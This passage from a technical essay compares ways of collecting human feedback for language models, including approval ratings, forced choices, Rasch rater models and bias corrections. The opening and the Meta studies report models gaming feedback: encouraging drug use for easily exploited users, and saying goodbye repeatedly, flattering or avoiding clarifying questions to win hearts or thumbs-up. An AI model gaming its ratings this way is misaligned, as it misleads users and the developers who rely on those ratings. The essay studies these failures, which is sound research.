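These users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often this happens. The problem is not specific to approval ratings, because a user who prefers responses that encourage drug use would probably choose them in a side-by-side comparison too. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. Forced choices by outside annotators may therefore be safer than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mainly because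 of who is judging.

### Training on real reactions

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback combined with crowdworkers' judgments, then used it to train BlenderBot 3x, a new version of the chatbot. Evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses to be good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from users' feedback, because the reward model also learned from the crowdworkers' judgments.

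Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million responses, labelling each 1 if it had received a heart reaction from the user and 0 otherwise. No reaction therefore counted the same as disapproval. If only 0.1% of responses get a heart, the criterion is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average response. Under the earlier formula, each label then provides only 0.011 units of Fisher information, so about 56 labels would be needed to match one approval rating with a centred criterion. A large company can collect that many because the labels cost it almost nothing.

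Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and compared three versions on live users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
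|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was 280 extra hearts per million responses. The model became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and sometimes repeatedly said goodbye when the user had no intention of leaving. In the training data, responses containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart because users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation, even though a goodbye doesn't make the response any better.

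Goodbyes probably account for little of the 28%. If the additional 2.1% of responses with "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the rest may come from the warmer tone, and we can't tell from the hearts whether users found the responses more useful or just felt more like reacting. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using Meta AI, but this doesn't show that training a model to earn hearts makes people stay.

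A later project at Meta decided against using reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But the researchers identified several ways in which a language model could exploit the thumbs:

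- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and clicked on the final answer instead, so the reward favoured long answers over questions.
- Many gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict it by recognising the use.
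- Reward models also paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Balancing the labels within each kind of prompt would address the difference between uses. The timing of clicks is harder to correct, because users may leave both a useful clarifying question and a dull response unrated. Annotators who have to choose between a clarifying question and a premature answer can at least record a preference for the question.

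Nie and colleagues kept the thumbs ratings only as an additional score for choosing which responses to train on. The main reward, which came from trained annotators' comparisons, also had problems. Reward models for the twelfth version scored its responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. When users tried that version, a measure of their engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had optimized the model too heavily for an unreliable reward, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65%.

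## Designs and corrections that recover lost information

A company can recover much of the information that approval ratings lose. The cheapest remedies keep the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but include some responses of known quality, or have more than one rater judge the same response. More expensive remedies change the task, for example by asking for grades instead of a yes or no, or by adding comparisons.

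### Responses of known quality

Suppose a company mixes responses that experts have already judged into its raters' ordinary work. The shares of good and bad ones that the raters approve give H and F. Since the approval rate is p × H + (1 − p) × F, the company can solve for p, the share of good responses:

p = (approval rate − F) / (H − F)

In the earlier example, raters approved 64% of a model's responses before they relaxed their criterion and 77% afterwards. With H = 0.80 and F = 0.40, the estimated share of good responses before the shift is 0.24/0.40 = 60%. With H = 0.90 and F = 0.574, the estimate afterwards is 0.196/0.326, which is also 60%. The correction removes the effect of a criterion shift that all raters share, as long as the company measures H and F again after the shift.

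Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge responses. In the notation used here, their formula for its variance is

[A(1 − A)/n + p²H(1 − H)/m₁ + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (H − F)²

where A is the approval rate for n ordinary responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known good and known bad ones. Because of the division by (H − F)², the estimate becomes unstable as H approaches F. The table assumes that 60% of responses are good, the raters are unbiased, and there are so many ordinary ratings that they add no error.

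| d′ | H − F | Standard error with 100 good and 100 bad known responses | Known responses needed for a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 4 points | 330 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 9 points | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 18 points | 7,100 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 36 points | 28,900 |

Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 known responses narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 points, partly because the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. The estimated share of good responses in that example is zero, since F and the approval rate are both 30%. If 60% of the responses were good, a 95% interval 10 points wide would require about 560 known responses with the same judge (H = 0.9, F = 0.3).

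The correction can also add more error than it removes. With 200 known responses, its standard error for the stricter raters above is at least 8 points, while their uncorrected approval rate is only 4 points too high. Experts who can label 200 known responses could instead judge 200 random responses from the model itself, which would estimate the share of good ones with a standard error of 3.5 points. So the correction is worthwhile mainly if the company can reuse the known responses for many models, or make them easily by inserting errors into correct ones.

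Reusing H and F across models is risky because their values may differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same H and F for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (H − F = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). The correction divided the raw gap, which already favored the wrong model, by 0.38 and so made it larger.

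When Fiedler measured H and F separately for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. A different estimator did better. It starts with the share of each model's expert-labelled answers that were good and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that share. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points. Fiedler recommends checking H − F for every model before trusting any correction.

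The known responses can also change the criterion they are meant to measure. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people became more lenient when bad examples became more common, so raters may relax their criterion if a company adds many bad responses to a mostly good stream.

### A criterion for each rater

If a company records who gave each label, it can correct for differences in strictness between raters, which a single pair of H and F, or a single shift like BCO's, cannot do. In a Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, the log-odds that rater j approves response i are

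log [P / (1 − P)] = qᵢ − cⱼ

This is the approval formula used for training algorithms, with a separate criterion for each rater. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, fitted a version with four grades to marks from a British clinical examination for physicians. Two examiners watched each performance and marked it independently. Differences in strictness between examiners accounted for 12% of the variance that the model attributed to candidates, tasks and examiners. Adjusting for these differences would have changed the result for 4.1% of 10,145 candidates.

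This kind of model works only if shared responses connect the raters. McManus and colleagues describe a case where examiners A to D work at one centre and E to H at another. If the second group gives lower marks, its examiners may be stricter or its candidates weaker, and the marks can't show which. If E then examines alongside A, all eight become comparable.

Raters can be linked indirectly, through other raters. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* had 99 raters each judge four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, with the last rater linked to the first. This connects everyone, but errors accumulate along the chain. With one score per piece, the estimated difference in strictness between raters on opposite sides of the ring would have a standard error about five times the noise in one judgement. Raters' strictness probably has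 a standard deviation of only about half the noise in one judgement, so the estimate would be worthless. Assigning the shared responses at random gives much shorter chains.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) suggest three to five raters per response, with overlap between groups of raters. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries on seven-point scales. A model called T5 had the highest average rating of any model. When they adjusted for raters' strictness and overuse of the middle of the scale, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries.

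The new ranking may not be more accurate, though. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so their strictness should have affected every model about equally. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also could not estimate a joint version of their statistical model, so they fitted it separately for each source of summaries, and the adjusted scores may not share a zero point. They present the work as a proof of concept.

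Many raters give too few labels for a separate estimate. A hierarchical model, such as the one in *Interacting with fallible AI*, assumes that each person's d′ and c come from bell curves for the whole group, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. Suppose a rater has judged ten responses known to be good and ten known to be bad, and appears to have c = 1. If criteria in the group average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate for this rater is about 0.74. With enough raters, a hierarchical model can also estimate whether the curves for good and bad responses have different widths. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* explains that one person's yes-or-no labels under a single condition can't reveal this.

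Some models, like DeCarlo's model of essay graders, need no answer key. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's hit and false-alarm rates along with the most likely true labels, and *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends it to items that differ in difficulty. But agreement between raters can't reveal a shift in criterion that they all share. If everyone's criterion rises by one unit, a Rasch model fits the labels equally well by lowering the estimated quality of every response by one unit.

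Most rater models also assume that each rater's strictness is constant, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets strictness change over time. Question order and the group that a comment targets can also affect ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate hate speech and found that the models differed from people in how much these two factors affected their ratings, as well as in strictness.

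### One rater for both responses

To compare two models, a company can have the same rater approve or disapprove each model's response to a prompt, one at a time. The rater's strictness and the prompt's difficulty then affect both labels. This design doesn't require an answer key or an estimate of how strict each rater is.

In the Rasch model, the criterion cancels exactly in pairs where the rater approves only one response. The odds that it is A rather than B are

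e^(q_A − c) / e^(q_B − c) = e^(q_A − q_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer can train an ordinary reward model on these pairs. However, the scores will be on a different scale from those learned from forced choices, because at d′ = 1 and c = 0 the better response wins 83% of these pairs and 76% of forced choices. Mixing the two kinds of label without rescaling would distort the scores.

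Düvel and Kopiez recommend McNemar's test for labels of this kind. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs in which the rater approved only the first or only the second model's response, the test statistic is (n₁ − n₂)²/(n₁ + n₂), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 100 pairs and d′ = 1, unbiased raters would approve only the better response about 48 times and only the worse one about 10 times, for a statistic of 24.9. For strict raters (c = 1), the counts would be about 29 and 5, for a statistic of 16.9. Strict raters would also reject both responses about 65 times and approve both only about twice, so the labels still contain some information about level.

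The method assumes that the rater applies the same criterion to both responses, which is less likely if hours pass between the two ratings. If the ratings are close together, the rater may judge the second response against the first, making its label partly a comparison. The method also can't help with ordinary thumbs data, which are unpaired.

### Grades of approval and the ROC curve

With a five-point scale, a rater uses four criteria at once. Counting every grade from 5 down to some cut-off as approval gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each cut-off. Suppose d′ = 1 and the criteria are one standard deviation apart:

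| Counted as approval | H | F | z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1 |

Plotting H against F for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Raters with the same sensitivity but different strictness fall at different points on the same curve, while a more sensitive rater's curve bows further towards the top left corner. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe how to get such a curve from yes-or-no labels by making the same person more or less willing to say yes and measuring H and F each time. Asking for grades, or for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then whether the rater is sure, gives several points on the curve without this extra work.

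The curve also tests the assumption of equal widths. Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain that if both distributions are normal and equally wide, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line that has a slope of 1 and crosses the vertical axis at d′. If the evidence from bad responses is 1.5 times as spread out as the evidence from good ones, the slope is 1.5.

The area under the ROC curve equals accuracy in forced choice, a result known as the area theorem. If the criterion is set exactly at the evidence for one bad response, the hit rate is the share of good responses with stronger evidence, which is the probability that a random good response beats that bad one. Averaging this probability over all bad responses gives forced-choice accuracy. It also gives the average height of the ROC curve, which equals the area under it because the false-alarm rate F runs from 0 to 1.

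The theorem holds even if the distributions aren't bell curves, provided that a response produces the same evidence whether the rater sees it alone or in a pair, the two impressions are independent, and the rater always picks the response with the stronger evidence, without position bias. With equal-width bell curves, the area is Φ(d′/√2), or 76% at d′ = 1. Joining the four points in the table with straight lines gives 74%, because the lines run below the curve. If forced-choice accuracy is much higher than the area, that is evidence that seeing both responses makes the judgement easier.

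Grades also reduce the information lost when a rater's criterion is off-centre. In this example, a five-point rating provides 0.91 units of Fisher information about a response of average quality, compared with 0.64 for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the rater becomes stricter by one standard deviation, the five-point rating provides 0.86 units and the approval rating 0.44. But grades don't remove differences in strictness between raters, so pooling their ratings still lowers measured sensitivity.

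### Combining ratings and comparisons

Ratings give information about how good a response is, and comparisons about how two responses differ, so a company may want both. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), a family of models that learns one set of scores from ratings and comparisons together. Each response has a score θ. The outcome of a comparison depends on the difference between two scores, and SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary response whose score is θ₀. It estimates θ₀ from the data and uses it as the criterion for all raters.

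The researchers tested SCoRa on simulated data for 100 items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the pairs were random, it hardly mattered how they divided the budget, though comparisons alone did slightly better. A mixture did better when a few items were far better than the rest, the accuracy measure gave much more weight to the best items, and the simulation used ratings first to find promising items and then mostly compared those.

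When ratings were yes-or-no and a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either method alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget did about equally well. Fageot and colleagues, much like Goldberger and Rudi, explain that ratings are good for rough sorting and comparisons for separating the best items.

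The 0.9 required a very large budget of 100,000 units, enough for 100 ratings of every item even when ratings received only 10% of it. The simulated raters also shared one threshold, so the results don't show how SCoRa performs when raters differ in strictness. Giving each rater a separate θ₀ would be a natural extension, but it would need the same links between raters as a Rasch model.

Combining approval ratings with forced choices can also reveal a drift in users' criterion for approval, as it did with votes on Chatbot Arena. If users approve 70% of responses both this year and last year, but this year's model wins 64% of comparisons against last year's, users' criterion must have risen by about 0.5 standard deviations.

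### More than two answers in a comparison

A company that prefers forced choice can recover some of the information this method discards by giving raters more options. In a model like SCoRa, a "both are bad" vote could count as two disapprovals instead of a tie. Raters can also say how much better one response is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often discard this detail. Llama 3's developers, for example, collected four degrees of preference, then merged the two strongest and left out the rest.

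Liu and colleagues instead turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and train the reward model with the loss

−Z log S(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) log S(r₂ − r₁)

Their method assumes that the average Z equals the share of people who prefer the first response. For example, if 80% prefer it, 60% of annotators might answer "better" and 40% "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each label is then less noisy, with a variance of 0.06 compared with 0.16 for a forced choice. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer-grained labels were more accurate on familiar and new kinds of data, and including some ties also helped.

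The assumption fails if annotators use "same" too freely. The two raters in the earlier example of indecision both have d′ = 1, so they would pick the better response in 76% of forced choices. The rater who answers "no preference" for 22% of pairs has an average Z of 0.75, while the one who does so for 60% of pairs has an average of 0.66. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what each answer means, for instance that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This may help, but annotators would have to guess what other people think.

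Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signs of strength only to rank pairs from strong to weak preferences within a group, such as all the pairs that one annotator judged. The reward model then learns to give strongly preferred responses a larger lead. The researchers tried three signs of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair:

| Sign of a strong preference | Change on the RewardBench 2 benchmark |
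|---|---|
| Agreement between the four annotators | +3.0 points |
| The annotator called the preference clear, not slight | +0.6 points, not significant |
| A quick decision | Performed poorly |

Response time would be the easiest of these to collect because a website can record it automatically. In simulations where stronger preferences led to faster decisions, Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to match an ordinary reward model with only 61–83% as much data. They suspect this approach failed on MultiPref because annotators also had to explain their choices, which obscured how long they took to decide.

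The method matched the ordinary reward model with about 30% fewer pairs when it used annotator agreement as the sign of strength. But measuring agreement requires four annotators to judge every pair, and the experiment doesn't show whether collecting one judgment each on four times as many pairs would have worked better.

### A criterion that follows the response

None of these methods corrects for a criterion that depends on some feature of the response. In the earlier example, raters approved 77% of a friendly model's responses, although only 60% were good. If the company measures H and F on plain responses, the corrected estimate of the share that were good is 92%. Modeling a separate criterion for each rater doesn't fix this, because all the raters favor friendly responses. Having the same rater judge both responses doesn't help either if only one of the responses is friendly. If friendliness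 earned the same bonus in a forced choice, the friendly response would beat an equally good plain one 62% of the time.

A company that suspects a feature such as friendliness affects ratings can test this by writing friendly and plain versions of the same known responses and measuring H and F for each version. This only works for features somebody has thought to test. The company must also decide whether friendliness is part of what makes a response good, and it can't determine that from the labels.

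### Choosing a design for a fixed budget

Suppose a company wants to know which of two similar models is better and can pay raters to read 2,000 responses, enough for 2,000 ratings or 1,000 forced choices. The standard deviation is 0.5 for raters' criteria and 1 for prompt difficulty, both in units of the noise in one judgement. The table gives the standard error of the estimated difference in quality, in the same units, assuming that each judgement is equally noisy in every design and there is no position bias.

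| Design | Average criterion at the models' level | Average criterion 1 unit too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratings, different raters and prompts | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Approval ratings, one rater judges both responses | 0.067 | 0.074 |
| Forced choice | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Five-point ratings, one rater judges both responses | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Choice with "slightly" or "clearly" better | 0.048 | 0.048 |

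Approval ratings from different raters and prompts would need 2.25 times as much reading as forced choices to be equally precise, or 2.65 times as much if the raters are too strict. Knowing every rater's criterion exactly would lower the 0.084 only to about 0.081, because most of the extra variation comes from the prompts. Having one rater judge both responses removes much more of the extra variation.

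The last two designs do best because they record how large the difference seems. The 0.048 figure depends on raters drawing the line between "slightly" and "clearly" in the best place. Real five-point ratings will often do worse than those in the table because raters crowd their grades at the top of the scale. In the gesture study by Wolfert and colleagues, comparisons were also faster and more reliable than ratings. For choosing between two models, the best use of the money is therefore probably a comparison with degrees of preference, with the order of the responses swapped in half of the pairs.

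If the company instead wants to know what share of one model's responses is good, forced choices between that model's responses don't help. With raters like those in the first example (H = 0.80, F = 0.40), the best way to divide 2,000 ratings is about 1,050 for ordinary responses, 520 for known good ones and 430 for known bad ones, which gives a standard error of 5 points. Using all 2,000 on ordinary responses would lower the standard error to 1 point, but the estimate would be 4 points too high, or 17 if the raters had relaxed their criterion. An expert could get the same 5-point standard error by judging about 90 random responses, so the raters are worth using only if the company already has the known responses.

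For finding the best few of many responses to a prompt, the SCoRa simulations support collecting one or more quick ratings of each response, then using the rest of the budget to compare the responses that most raters approved.
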